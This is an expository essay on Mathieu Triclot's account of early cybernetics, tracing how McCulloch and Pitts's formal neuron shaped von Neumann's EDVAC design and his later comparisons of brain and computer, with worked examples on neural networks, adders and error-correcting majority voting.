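# Mathieu Triclot on von Neumann, McCulloch and Pitts, and the first comparisons of brain and computer

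## Mathieu Triclot and his account of the first cybernetics

Mathieu Triclot is a French philosopher of technology who writes about the period when scientists first described brains and computers in the same terms. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts published a mathematical model of the nerve cell. In 1945 the mathematician John von Neumann drew on it to set out the logic of an electronic computer. All three belonged to cybernetics, an American scientific movement of the 1940s and 1950s. Triclot studies the idea of information that the movement produced and holds that this idea mattered most in the debate over how the computer relates to the brain.

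Mathieu Triclot is a senior lecturer in philosophy at the University of Technology of Belfort-Montbéliard. His author page at HEAD – Genève lists the history of computer science, artificial intelligence, cybernetics and video games among his fields. Four of his works are relevant to this subject. His thesis, *La constitution de la notion d'information* (2006), for which the library record also names Daniel Parrochia, was subtitled *Le moment cybernétique*. The book that followed in 2008 has the title and subtitle reversed. In a 2007 article, *Information et entropie. Un double jeu avec les probabilités*, he asks what the mathematical measure of information measures. He also wrote a chapter, *Ontology and politics of information in the first cybernetics* (2024), in a volume edited by the philosopher Yuk Hui.

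In the introduction to that volume, Hui calls the 2008 book a key text on cybernetics. Agathe Martin (2014), in *Norbert Wiener*, praises Triclot's research as meticulous and pertinent but questions his view that Wiener left digital culture with a lasting split between a logic of property and control and a logic of freedom. Neither comment covers Triclot's account of the comparison of brain and computer, which has to be checked against the cyberneticians' own papers and reports.

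### The movement and its dates

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, named cybernetics and defined it as the science of control and communication in the animal and the machine. Its two main concepts were information and feedback, in which the results of an action guide the next one, as when a thermostat turns the heating on or off according to the room's temperature. Triclot's conference paper *Norbert Wiener's politics and the history of cybernetics* (2006) describes the movement as a by-product of the Second World War and an alliance of applied mathematicians, engineers and biologists. During the war, engineers had learned to speak of information in telegraphs, radars, calculators and anti-aircraft batteries. The cyberneticians asked whether they could speak of information in organisms and brains in the same way.

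Triclot uses "first cybernetics" to mean the circle around Wiener, McCulloch and von Neumann. This circle also included Pitts, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the engineer Julian Bigelow and social scientists such as Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead. Triclot distinguishes it from a "second cybernetics", which centred on self-organisation and whose leading figures were Heinz von Foerster and Francisco Varela.

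Triclot dates this first cybernetics from 1943 to 1956. Two founding papers appeared in 1943, one by McCulloch and Pitts and the other by Wiener, Rosenblueth and Bigelow, who used feedback to explain purposeful behaviour in living things. Triclot considers the second paper typical of how the movement did science, because a physiologist, an engineer and a mathematician wrote it together and published it in a philosophy journal. In 1956 a summer meeting at Dartmouth College launched symbolic AI, the programme that treats thinking as manipulating symbols by rules.

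Triclot concedes that the closing date is less obvious than the opening one, and he offers von Neumann's death in 1957 as an alternative. The choice matters to his argument because ending the movement with Dartmouth already implies that a rival programme displaced it. A chronology based on publications could run to 1958, when von Neumann's *The Computer and the Brain* came out.

### A success without a discipline

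Triclot finds a paradox in this history, which he says has led to "a cybernetics without cybernetics". The word "cybernetics" has almost vanished from university curricula, yet "feedback" and "information" are now in general use across the sciences and engineering, and engineers build machines that the cyberneticians only imagined. Machine learning, for instance, has revived connectionism, which models intelligence with networks of simple neuron-like units.

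His explanation begins with institutions. Wiener and his colleagues wanted to found a science, but they relied on events such as the Macy conferences rather than on university departments. At these conferences, held from 1946 to 1953, they debated with biologists and social scientists. Personal quarrels then weakened the group, and symbolic AI cast doubt on its scientific agenda. The group's research agendas also pulled in different directions, from computing and neurology to social science, and Triclot writes that cybernetics did not withstand these centrifugal forces for long.

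Politics also played a part. After the war Wiener refused to share his work with people he called "irresponsible militarists". He left computer science, where military agencies provided most of the money, and turned to prostheses for disabled people. Triclot thinks nobody can understand the split between cybernetics and artificial intelligence in the mid-1950s without this background, though he adds that it is only part of the explanation.

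No discipline controlled the use of the word "cybernetics", so others used it as they pleased. In 1957 the artist Nicolas Schöffer, who staged "cybernetic ballets" in which robots danced alongside people, wrote to Wiener about his work. Wiener replied drily that it had no direct connection with cybernetics.

The paradox applies to the United States; Triclot notes that cybernetics was a distinct discipline in the Soviet Union. *Detoxifying Cybernetics*, the chapter after his in Hui's volume, starts from the observation that most academic departments of cybernetics had disappeared by 1970. Triclot's contrast between departments and conferences is therefore too sharp if it covers the whole period, though it fits the years before 1956 better.

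### Digital and analogue, code and signal

Two pairs of terms recur throughout the debate. A digital device works with a finite set of separate states, such as 0 and 1, while an analogue device works with physical quantities that vary continuously. An abacus is digital, even though its beads move continuously, because its user reads each bead as either up or down and ignores the positions in between. Moving a bead by a millimetre therefore doesn't change the result. A slide rule is analogue because it multiplies by adding two lengths, so any small shift of the slide changes the answer.

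The second pair is Triclot's own. Suppose a wire in a computer carries five volts to stand for 1 and no voltage to stand for 0. Only convention ties five volts to 1. Engineers could reverse the assignment, or punch holes in paper tape instead, and the message would stay the same. Triclot calls information of this kind information-code. A symbol always needs some material to carry it, but any material that can hold the mark will work.

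Information-signal is information understood as the physical configuration itself, which nobody can separate from its matter and write down elsewhere. On this view, the information in a wire is the wire's actual state, including whether the voltage is 4.8 or 5.1, how long it takes to rise, and the noise on the line.

Triclot attributes the second conception to the cyberneticians and calls it physicalist. In his account, they accepted that digital computers and telegraph lines operate with symbols, but regarded that operation as a simplification of a continuous physical process. They claimed that the physical description is the basic one, and the practical success of symbolic computing does not refute that claim.

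The pair of terms goes back at least to the 2008 book, which the chapter cites for them. The cyberneticians spoke instead of the digital and the analogue, and of the discrete and the continuous. Showing that these distinctions correspond to Triclot's requires interpreting their texts.

### One formula and two readings

How Triclot reads such texts is clearest in the 2007 article. In 1948 Wiener and Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, each published a measure of the quantity of information. An earlier Bell engineer, Ralph Hartley, had proposed in 1928 that a message of n symbols, each chosen from s possible ones, contains n log s units of information. His measure treats every symbol as equally likely. Shannon allowed the probabilities to differ. With the bit as the unit, his measure for a source of messages is

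H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th symbol. Two equally likely symbols give 1 bit per symbol. If one symbol turns up three times in four and the other once in four, H falls to 0.811, because the receiver can partly guess what is coming. The figure tells an engineer how far a message can shrink. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible messages of 1,000 such symbols, but only about 2⁸¹¹ of them have any real chance of occurring, so 811 binary digits suffice to give each of these its own label.

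Shannon's H is a property of a source and its probabilities, so a single message has no quantity of information of its own. Triclot considers this a more serious restriction than Shannon's neglect of meaning, which is the familiar complaint. It is an obstacle for anyone who wants to state the information content of a strand of DNA, a program or an organism.

Shannon built his definition of information from the discrete case, a sequence of symbols, while Wiener started from the continuous case, a signal that varies over time. Wiener had worked on filtering noise out of signals and predicting their course, and before that on Brownian motion, the random jostling of small particles in a fluid. Each recognised the other's definition as equivalent to his own. Triclot adds that the two are not strictly identical, since Wiener's measure can take negative values.

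The disagreement began when people asked what the formula measures outside telecommunications. H has the same form as entropy in the physics of gases. Ludwig Boltzmann had written entropy as S = k ln W, where k is a constant and W is the number of microscopic arrangements of the molecules that produce the same observable state. Shannon called H "entropy" on von Neumann's advice. According to an anecdote Triclot repeats, von Neumann added that nobody really knows what entropy is, so the name would give Shannon an advantage in debates.

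Wiener and the physicist Léon Brillouin both believed that the resemblance was more than a matter of notation. They argued from Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that guards a door between a hot gas and a cold one. The demon lets fast molecules through to the hot side and slow ones to the cold side. Heat then flows from cold to hot without work, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. In 1929 the physicist Leo Szilard analysed a version with a single molecule and concluded that the law holds only if each of the demon's measurements produces at least k log 2 of entropy. That amount corresponds to one choice between two equally likely possibilities, or one bit.

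Brillouin turned this into a theory of measurement. Observing a molecule requires radiation, which produces entropy, so acquiring any knowledge produces entropy. He held that entropy measures how much we do not know about a system's microscopic state, and that the quantities of physics express an observer's limited knowledge.

Wiener instead asked how living things keep their order for a time while the world around them runs down. In his version, the demon works until the random motion of the gas overwhelms it. He suggested that enzymes may be temporary demons of this kind, and that whole organisms, including human beings, can be seen the same way. For him, information measures the degree of order in a physical system, whether or not anyone knows about it.

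Triclot traces the difference to two interpretations of probability. A probability is a degree of belief on the epistemic interpretation, and the frequency of an event in a long series on the frequentist one. Brillouin interpreted the probabilities in the entropy formula epistemically, while Wiener took chance to be part of the universe itself. The mathematics is compatible with both interpretations, and Triclot shows that Brillouin assumes the view of entropy he sets out to establish.

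Later physics undermined much of the analogy. Rolf Landauer and Charles Bennett showed in the 1960s and 1970s that a measurement can in principle be made without dissipating energy, and that dissipation is unavoidable only when the demon resets its memory. Triclot accepts this and calls the analogy largely out of date. He still thinks the difference between its two versions deserves study, partly because the critics mainly targeted Brillouin's version.

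Unlike other writers on the period, Triclot treats the philosophical disputes as part of the science, because they influenced which problems the researchers found urgent. Shannon complained in 1956 about the fanfare around cybernetics and asked his colleagues to return to the mathematical core. The engineer John Pierce joked that the word "cybernetics" lends glamour to a person or a book. The historian Jérôme Segal separates a strict mathematical concept of information from a looser notion that spreads between fields by metaphor. Triclot accepts that the mathematics of the 1948 definition was essentially complete and that no interpretation changed it. In his account, the interpretations affected the cybernetic research programme and, later, the algorithmic theory of information, which measures the complexity of individual sequences.

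The evidence in the article is stronger for a link between philosophy and research agenda than for which one influenced the other. Wiener's interest in organisms may have led him to treat information as order, rather than the other way round. Two authors are also a small sample. Triclot offers the argument as a hypothesis that partly explains the disagreement.

The 2007 article discusses von Neumann only in passing. A footnote places his theory of automata on Wiener's side, as an attempt to quantify organisation as a property that living things have independently of any observer. If the method is sound, von Neumann's remarks about what neurons physically do are part of his research and should help to explain which problems he took up.

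In Triclot's account, von Neumann borrowed the formal neuron, an idealised nerve cell that fires when the number of its active inputs reaches a threshold. He built the logic of a digital computer from switching units of the same kind, which he called E-elements. He then kept returning to what this idealisation hid, above all the continuous physical processes in neurons and machine components and the errors that reveal them. In doing so, he helped form a physical conception of information, which symbolic AI later displaced.

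## From logical neurons to the EDVAC computer, 1943–1945

Warren McCulloch wanted a theory of mind long before electronic computers existed. In the 1920s he postulated "psychons", the smallest mental events, which either happen or do not. In 1929 he thought that the impulses of nerve cells might be these events, because a nerve cell also either fires or stays silent. He lacked the mathematics to develop the idea, especially for impulses that travel round closed loops of cells. Around the end of 1941 he met Walter Pitts, who had the mathematics he needed. Pitts was in his teens and had no degree, but he had studied logic with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap and had joined a Chicago group that modelled nerve fibres with differential equations. Piccinini (2004), in *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain*, points out that mathematical work on networks of neurons was already well under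 way by 1943. McCulloch and Pitts were new in using logic and the theory of computation.

### The formal neuron

McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, made five assumptions:

1. A neuron either fires or does not.
2. A fixed number of its synapses, the junctions through which other neurons act on it, must be active almost simultaneously to make it fire. Its earlier activity does not change that number.
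3. The only delay that matters is the delay at the synapse.
4. One active inhibitory synapse is enough to stop the neuron from firing at that moment.
5. The connections between neurons never change.

The third assumption divides time into steps. If every synapse has the same delay, the state of the whole network at each step depends only on its state at the previous step. "Neuron 1 fires at step t", written N₁(t), is then a proposition that is either true or false, and logic can replace the differential equations.

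In the paper's diagrams, every neuron has a threshold of two. If neurons 1 and 2 each have one excitatory synapse on neuron 3, neuron 3 fires only when both were active one step earlier, which gives AND. If each has two excitatory synapses, either one is enough to make neuron 3 fire, which gives OR. If neuron 1 has two excitatory synapses and neuron 2 has an inhibitory one, neuron 3 fires when neuron 1 was active and neuron 2 was not.

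NOT appears only in this last combination, "1 and not 2". A neuron with no active excitatory input stays silent, so it cannot fire merely because another neuron is silent. A plain NOT therefore needs an extra excitatory input that is active at every step.

### A cold touch felt as heat

McCulloch and Pitts illustrated the method with an illusion. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment and then leaves it can produce a feeling of heat, while a longer touch feels cold. They assigned one neuron to each of four roles: heat receptor (1), cold receptor (2), sensation of heat (3) and sensation of cold (4). Their two conditions were:

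N₃(t) = N₁(t−1) or [N₂(t−3) and not N₂(t−2)]

N₄(t) = N₂(t−2) and N₂(t−1)

The network needs two more neurons. Neuron a repeats the cold receptor's signal one step late. Neuron b fires if a was active and the cold receptor was not, so it detects that the cold has just stopped. Neuron b excites the heat neuron. The cold neuron fires if a and the cold receptor were active together, meaning that the cold has lasted two steps.

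| Step | Neurons firing, one-step touch | Neurons firing, two-step touch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | cold receptor | cold receptor |
| 1 | a | cold receptor, a |
| 2 | b | a, sensation of cold |
| 3 | sensation of heat | b |
| 4 | none | sensation of heat |

The short touch produces heat and no cold, as it should. The longer touch produces cold at step 2, but the network also produces heat at step 4, when the touch ends. The paper's description of the illusion mentions only cold in this case, so the printed conditions do not quite match it. Requiring the cold receptor to be silent at t−4 as well would remove the unwanted heat, because the heat neuron would then respond only to a cold signal that lasted a single step.

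The slip does not affect the method, and McCulloch and Pitts did not claim that the network showed the skin's actual wiring. They noted that other networks could produce the same illusion. They were arguing that what a person perceives depends on the structure of the network between the world and the sensation.

### What the paper proved

McCulloch and Pitts showed how to write a logical expression for when each neuron fires in a network without loops. They also showed how to design such a network for any expression that is false when none of its input neurons fire, provided that the answer may arrive a few steps late.

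McCulloch and Pitts also dealt with some facts their assumptions leave out. For example, learning can change a real synapse. Suppose that neuron 1 can excite neuron 3 only after neurons 1 and 2 have once fired together. A network with fixed connections can do the same if the joint firing starts an impulse that keeps circulating in a loop as a record of the event. But they insisted that this formal equivalence was not a factual explanation. They believed that shorter-lived changes in a neuron's responsiveness come from continuous changes in its threshold, related to electrical and chemical conditions. Learning, in their view, is a lasting change that can survive sleep, convulsions and coma.

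Loops made the theory much harder. A neuron that re-excites itself keeps firing after a single input, so its activity shows that the input occurred at some time but not when. Piccinini describes the paper's treatment of loops as obscure and partly mistaken. In the 1950s the logician Stephen Kleene thought he had found a counterexample in it and rebuilt the theory. His version led to finite automata, abstract machines with a finite number of states.

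Only one paragraph of the paper concerns computation. In 1936 Alan Turing had defined a machine that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, and argued that it can carry out any calculation that follows a definite procedure. McCulloch and Pitts stated that their networks could compute the same numbers as Turing's machine if they had a tape and the means to read and move it. Without the tape, they wrote, networks with loops could compute only some of those numbers. A network of n neurons has at most 2ⁿ states, so its memory is limited.

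McCulloch and Pitts said these results were easy to show but gave no proof. Many later writers still credited them with proving that networks of formal neurons can compute whatever a Turing machine can. Piccinini traces the error partly to McCulloch, who made the stronger claim in a 1948 letter.

### From neurons to mind

McCulloch and Pitts end the paper with conclusions about mind. They wrote that a psychon, their unit of mental events, can be no less than the activity of one neuron. Since that activity stands for a proposition, they concluded that every mental event is about something and that the basic relations in psychology are those of two-valued logic. They also derived limits on knowledge. An OR neuron's firing does not show which input caused it, so someone who knew the whole network and its present state could predict its future but not reconstruct its past. They presented all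 this as an answer to the physiologist Charles Sherrington, who had despaired of finding a place for mind in the physical world.

Piccinini finds two separate steps in this argument. McCulloch and Pitts simplified neurons until logical formulas described them, and they assumed that each pulse carries the content of a proposition. He doubts that the first step justifies the second. The heat example supports his doubt. The formulas determine when neuron 4 fires, but McCulloch and Pitts stipulated that its firing means a sensation of cold.

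Neurophysiologists mostly ignored the theory. Mathematicians and engineers took it up, among them Wiener and von Neumann.

### The E-element

Von Neumann became a consultant to the Moore School of Electrical Engineering at the University of Pennsylvania in 1944. Engineers there had designed the ENIAC, an electronic calculator, and were beginning work on a successor, the EDVAC, which would keep its program in memory along with its numbers. In 1945 he wrote the *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*, which sets out the logic of the planned machine.

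He cites the 1943 paper in the chapter on the machine's basic elements, and it is the only publication he cites anywhere in the report. He observes there that the neurons of higher animals have two states, quiescent and excited, and that telegraph relays or vacuum tubes can imitate them in simplified form. Following McCulloch and Pitts, he sets aside the more complicated behaviour of neurons:

- thresholds;
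- temporal summation, in which stimuli that arrive at different moments add up;
- relative inhibition, which makes firing harder without preventing it;
- changes in the threshold after earlier stimulation.

Von Neumann then allows fixed thresholds of two and three again because they are convenient. He notes that the nervous system presumably has no common clock, whereas a machine can use one to keep its delays exact.

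Von Neumann calls the resulting unit an E-element and draws it as a circle. It sends out a pulse after a fixed delay if enough of its excitatory inputs are active and no inhibitory input is active. One active excitatory input is enough unless he marks a higher threshold.

Von Neumann expects the real machine to consist of vacuum tubes, but he uses an imaginary unit in his analysis. He says that analysing actual tubes would raise questions of radio engineering too early, while the arrangement of the arithmetic and the control is still undecided. He calls the simplification temporary and expects the designers to return to the electrical behaviour of the elements later.

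### Adding one and one

Addition shows what such units can do. To add two binary digits, a circuit must produce a sum digit and a carry. The sum digit is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and the carry is 1 if both are. Four threshold units are enough:

- Unit P has threshold 1 and receives both digits, so it computes OR.
- Unit Q has threshold 2 and receives both digits, so it computes AND.
- Unit S, for the sum, has threshold 1. P excites it and Q inhibits it.
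- Unit C, for the carry, has threshold 1 and repeats Q, so that the carry arrives together with the sum.

For 1 + 1, both inputs are active at step 0, and P and Q fire at step 1. At step 2, C fires, but S does not fire because Q's inhibition overrides P's excitation. The carry is 1 and the sum digit is 0, so the result is binary 10, or two. For 1 + 0, only P fires at step 1 and only S at step 2, so the result is 01.

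Von Neumann's adder has a third input, because adding longer numbers means including the carry from the previous position. The EDVAC was to process numbers one digit at a time, starting with the lowest. At each position the carry is 1 if at least two of the three inputs are 1, which a unit of threshold 2 can detect. The sum digit is 1 if exactly one or all three inputs are 1. The circuit feeds the carry back to the input in time for the next pair of digits. For 1 + 1, it first produces a 0 and a carry, then adds the carry to two zeros to produce a 1. The four-unit circuit outputs both digits of the answer together, while von Neumann's outputs them one after the other and can add numbers of any length with the same few elements.

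### The "original sin"

Triclot calls the E-element the "original sin" of the EDVAC report. He argues that von Neumann took a shortcut by treating the physical processes as digital, which masked their complexity, and that this complexity reappears whenever a calculation fails or goes wrong.

The description of what the model omits is accurate. An E-element never misfires, its threshold never drifts, and its pulses never arrive late. McCulloch had knowingly left out the same things. In a letter of about February 1943, which Piccinini quotes, he explained that the 1943 model covered only the regular behaviour of the nervous system. Physical and chemical changes often disturb that behaviour, but he had systematically excluded them because he thought they belonged to a theory of error rather than a theory of knowledge. Triclot's point about error therefore applies to the 1943 paper as well as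 to the computer report.

"Masked" is too strong for the report by itself, since von Neumann lists the properties he ignores and says the simplification is provisional. The omission is also mostly harmless for an engineer, who can choose reliable tubes and suitable voltages separately from working out how the units connect. It becomes more of a problem when someone uses the finished design to learn about the brain, because von Neumann introduced part of the resemblance between brain and computer himself when he built the machine's logic from units modelled on simplified neurons.

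### Notation or design

Piccinini argues that the neuron model gave von Neumann more than a set of symbols for describing the EDVAC. In his account, von Neumann took from it a technique for combining a few simple parts into circuits that carry out given logical functions, and this technique became part of what engineers now call logic design. The adder supports this account, since its carry depends on a threshold and its sum digit on both a threshold and inhibition.

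There are reasons to limit the credit given to McCulloch and Pitts. Claude Shannon had shown in 1938 how to design relay circuits with two-valued logic, without reference to neurons, and the ENIAC's engineers already used vacuum tubes as on-off switches. The formal neuron did add a fixed delay in every unit, which suited a machine that works in regular steps. Even here von Neumann departed from biology, since he thought real nervous systems lacked the common clock he wanted.

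The larger features of the EDVAC owe still less to the model. Von Neumann compares the machine's input and output organs with sensory and motor neurons, but the comparison does not determine how those organs work. Neither the decision to store the program in memory nor the decision to process digits one at a time follows from the properties of a formal neuron. If he had drawn the same circuits with idealised relays, the machine could have been the same. The diagrams were, however, useful enough for others to adopt. According to the biographer Andrew Hodges, whom Piccinini cites, Turing was using von Neumann's notation for logical networks by 1946.

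Historians of science tend to place the importance of the 1943 paper in the study of minds and brains rather than in the construction of machines. Abraham, in *(Physio)logical Circuits*, notes its reputation as a landmark in cybernetics and as fundamental to cognitive science. Lily Kay lists among its major leaps the idea that binary logic was the means to understand the brain.

### Couffignal's calculating office

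In *La machine à gouverner*, Triclot (2010) also studies a machine that followed a different model, the "governing machine" that the Dominican priest and logician Dominique Dubarle imagined in *Le Monde* in December 1948, in a review of Wiener's *Cybernetics*. The machine would collect data on production, markets and average human reactions and calculate the state's best policy. Anyone who resisted would have to choose between ruin and cooperation. Triclot argues that this fantasy reflected how French designers already thought of calculating machines, as tools for managing organisations.

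The main designer was Louis Couffignal, who directed the mechanical calculation laboratory of the Institut Blaise Pascal, which the French national research agency founded in 1946. After visiting the principal American projects, he concluded that the Americans had taken the wrong approach. He proposed a machine that would replace an office of human calculators and copy its division of labour, with different phases of a calculation running at the same time. He argued that the machine could do without a large electronic memory if it recorded its intermediate results on a tape in the order it would need them. He expected it to be at least as fast as the American machines and to use parts that were much less delicate.

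Couffignal's reasoning made some sense in early 1948, when nobody had a good solution to the problem of memory. But it left him with a machine that had no large memory, no stored program and no conditional branching (the ability to choose the next instruction according to an earlier result). For these reasons, Triclot does not count it as a computer. The project failed and ended in 1952.

The case shows that a guiding analogy can change a design. Couffignal avoided building a memory by planning his machine's work the way an office plans who does what and when. Triclot contrasts this with von Neumann's logical design, which he says drew on Turing as well as on McCulloch and Pitts. Yet he identifies the decisive idea in the birth of computing as Turing's universal machine, a single machine that can perform any calculation given the right program. The 1943 paper refers to Turing's work, but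 its formal neurons would not have given Couffignal the stored program his machine lacked.

Triclot also warns against treating these years as a clean break. He quotes the historian Pierre Mounier-Kuhn, who found that punched-card equipment, analogue calculators, relay machines and Couffignal's designs competed to meet the demand for calculation until the mid-1950s. Other historians, including Jon Agar and Delphine Gardey, have traced the computer back to office machinery and state administration, whereas earlier accounts stressed logic. Von Neumann's use of neurons was unusual in that longer history, unlike Couffignal's starting point.

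## Von Neumann's revisions of the brain–computer comparison, 1946–1958

In 1945 von Neumann called the E-element a temporary simplification. Triclot writes that von Neumann "never ceased to return" to this shortcut. He discussed it in a 1946 letter, a 1948 lecture, a 1952 lecture series and his last book. Each time he revised the comparison of brain and computer, though not always in the direction Triclot describes.

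### The letter to Wiener

On 29 November 1946 von Neumann wrote to Wiener that they and Pitts had started with the wrong object, the human nervous system, which he called "the most complicated object under the sun". The theory of formal neurons had not made the task easier. In his view, McCulloch, Pitts and Turing had shown with "absolute and hopeless generality" that for any procedure that can be defined exactly, there is a network of neurons that can carry it out.

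Von Neumann then argued that if a suitable network exists for every behaviour, observing a behaviour does not reveal which network produces it. Scientists would have to examine the nerve cells themselves, and he thought their methods were far too crude for this. He compared it to investigating the ENIAC with instruments two feet across and a fire hose.

Von Neumann proposed to begin with viruses instead of the brain. A virus is far simpler than a brain, or even a single cell, but it reproduces, which he considered a decisive feature of life. Scientists could hope to describe all its parts and how they fit together.

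In 1946, von Neumann complained that McCulloch and Pitts's theory would fit any brain, so it could not help anyone understand the real one. Triclot makes a different objection, that the E-element hides physical processes. Both objections are reasons to study how cells physically work.

### Neurons and vacuum tubes

Von Neumann, in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture he gave in Pasadena in September 1948, put figures on the comparison.

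| | Vacuum tube | Neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Number in one system | about 10⁴ in a large computer | about 10¹⁰ in the central nervous system |
| Highest rate of operation | about 1,000,000 per second | about 200 per second |
| Width of the controlling space | about 1 millimetre | about 1/1000 millimetre |
| Volume and energy use | about a billion times the neuron's | – |

Tubes can operate 5,000 times as fast as neurons, but von Neumann reduced this figure to about 2,000 because tubes in computers rarely run at full rate. A tube used a billion times as much space and energy as a neuron and worked somewhat over a thousand times as fast, so he concluded that it was about a million times less efficient.

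Von Neumann traced the difference in volume to the width of the controlling space, which is the gap between the cathode, which emits electrons, and the grid, which regulates their flow, in a vacuum tube, and the thickness of the cell membrane in a neuron. A ratio of 1,000 in width gives a ratio of a billion in volume. Biologists now know that the membrane is less than a hundredth as thick as he assumed, so the agreement between this calculation and the actual difference in volume was partly luck.

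Engineers could not simply build smaller tubes, because metal parts very close together can touch and fuse, whereas a damaged nerve membrane usually repairs itself. Von Neumann therefore attributed the size of computers partly to their materials, which supports Triclot's view that he cared about the physics of components.

These figures treat neurons as switches, and von Neumann knew the objections to doing so. Much of the body's activity depends on chemicals in the blood, whose effects vary continuously. The control of blood pressure combines discrete and continuous processes. A nerve carries the pressure signal in separate impulses, muscles respond, and the flow of blood then changes the pressure continuously. Even a single neuron gives a graded response to a stimulus too weak to make it fire.

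Von Neumann answered that a vacuum tube also responds continuously under some conditions. He proposed to call an organ all-or-none if it works that way under suitable conditions and the larger system normally uses it under those conditions. By this definition, a neuron can be digital even though its chemistry is continuous. He admitted that the definition relied on common sense about what an organ is for. For the rest of the lecture he treated organisms as purely digital, which Triclot describes as a return to the shortcut in order to justify it.

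Von Neumann found an important difference in how nerves and computers represent numbers. A nerve expresses a quantity by how often it fires, whereas a computer writes it in digits. For example, a nerve might send 125 impulses per second under high pressure and 71 under lower pressure. To express a number of about a million, a computer needs 20 binary digits and a nerve that counts impulses needs a million of them. But losing one impulse changes the number by only one, while an error in the computer's leading binary digit changes it by more than half a million.

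The longer a calculation is, the more reliable each step must be. Von Neumann estimated that a fast computer might perform 10¹² operations on one problem, so the chance of error in each had to be well below one in 10¹². Engineers considered a telephone relay excellent if it failed only once in 10⁹ operations. Formal logic ignored both the number of steps and the chance that a step would fail. He expected a logic that included them to resemble thermodynamics.

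### Recognising a triangle

Von Neumann considered the 1943 theorem the most significant result so far of treating neurons as simple units. But the theorem covers only behaviour that can be described completely and unambiguously in words, and he asked whether all behaviour can be described this way.

Von Neumann's example was vision. It is easy to say how an organism might recognise a triangle with three straight sides. The description gets longer if it must also cover triangles with curved sides, with gaps in their sides, or marked only by shading. A complete list would be very long, with vague boundaries. Recognising triangles is also only a small part of the general ability to see that two things look alike, and nobody knew whether describing that ability would take a thousand volumes or millions.

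Von Neumann suggested that the simplest way to define visual similarity might be to describe the connections in the visual part of the brain. A logical formula is shorter than the network that carries it out in simple cases, but in very complicated cases the network might be shorter than any formula. The 1943 theorem would still be true but no help, because nobody could write the description it requires.

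The physiologist Ralph Gerard asked about this condition in the discussion. Von Neumann replied that in 10 or 20 years scientists might be able to describe everything the nervous system outwardly does. They could then design a network that did the same, but it might be too large to fit in the physical universe. He said the real problem was to find a network that fits inside a skull and runs on the body's energy supply.

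Von Neumann offered the recognition argument only as a possibility. It also concerns complexity, since an engineer could in principle reproduce a pattern of connections in another material. It therefore gives little support to Triclot's claim that von Neumann thought information was inseparable from its matter. Von Neumann still wanted a new theory that was "essentially logical", though he expected logic to become more like neurology rather than the reverse.

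### A machine that copies itself

The last part of the lecture returned to reproduction, the feature that had attracted von Neumann to viruses. Organisms produce offspring as complicated as themselves, although one might expect a machine to build only things simpler than itself, since it must contain both a plan of what it builds and the means to carry it out.

Von Neumann imagined a reservoir in which about a dozen kinds of elementary parts float in large numbers. Machine A can build any machine from a description made of these parts. Machine B can copy any description. Machine C makes A build the machine described and B copy the description, then inserts the copy into the new machine and releases it. If A, B and C together receive a description of themselves, they build a copy of themselves that contains the same description.

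The description covers the three machines but not itself, which avoids an infinite regress. The system uses the description once as instructions and once as something to copy. Von Neumann compared it to a gene, and accidental changes in it to mutations, but noted that a real gene probably gives only general cues. He based the scheme on Turing's universal machine, which also works from a description of another machine.

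### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

In *The Stability of Biological Systems*, McCulloch recalled that von Neumann used to ask how people can still think, speak and walk after three glasses of whiskey or three cups of coffee, which are enough to change the thresholds of their neurons. Von Neumann also asked how unreliable elements could produce reliable results.

He had given a partial answer in the 1948 discussion. A machine that makes one error in 10¹⁰ operations will make about 100 errors in a problem of 10¹² operations. If three such machines compare results after every operation and continue with the majority's result, the chance of failure over the whole problem falls to about one in 33 million. This calculation leaves out errors in the comparison itself.

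Von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, assumed that the voting unit could fail too. His "majority organ" has three inputs and fires if at least two are active. It can also compute AND if one input is permanently off, since it then fires only when both others are active, and OR if one input is permanently on.

Suppose all three inputs should carry the same signal, and each is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if exactly two inputs are wrong or if all three are:

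3η²(1 − η) + η³ = 3η² − 2η³

The unit itself fails with probability ε, and a failure reverses its output. The output is therefore wrong if the majority is wrong and the unit works, or if the majority is right and the unit fails. Adding the two cases gives the new probability of error:

η' = (1 − ε)(3η² − 2η³) + ε(1 − 3η² + 2η³)

η' = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

If a majority organ fails with probability ε = 0.01 and each of its three inputs is independently wrong with probability η = 0.1, the majority of the inputs is wrong with probability 0.03 − 0.002 = 0.028. The organ's output is then wrong with probability 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.028, or about 0.037. If three independent outputs of this quality go into another majority organ, the error falls again. If the organs fail one time in five, the error rises instead.

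| Rounds of voting | Error if ε = 0.01 | Error if ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 3.7% | 21.7% |
| 2 | 1.4% | 27.2% |
| 3 | 1.06% | 30.9% |
| Many | 1.03% | 50% |

The error cannot fall below ε, because the last unit can itself fail. At an error of 50%, the output is useless, since it is as likely to be wrong as right.

The boundary between the two outcomes is ε = 1/6. To find it, von Neumann looked for error levels that a round of voting leaves unchanged, so that η' = η. One is always 1/2. The others are

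η = ½[1 ± √((1 − 6ε)/(1 − 2ε))]

If ε is below 1/6, an error that starts below 1/2 settles at the smaller of these. If ε is above 1/6, the number under the square root is negative and no such level exists, so the error drifts to 1/2. Close to 1/2, voting multiplies the error's distance from 1/2 by 3/2, and the unit's own failures multiply it by 1 − 2ε. The product is greater than 1 only when ε is less than 1/6.

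The calculation assumes that the three inputs should agree, which is not true everywhere in a working network. Von Neumann found a construction that works for any network without loops, but it requires ε below 0.0073, so units that fail 1% of the time are not good enough. He noted that extra rounds of voting could relax this limit. The greater problem was the number of units, which roughly triples with each additional step of computation. A computation 160 steps deep would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ units, which he estimated to be somewhat more than the number of electrons in the universe.

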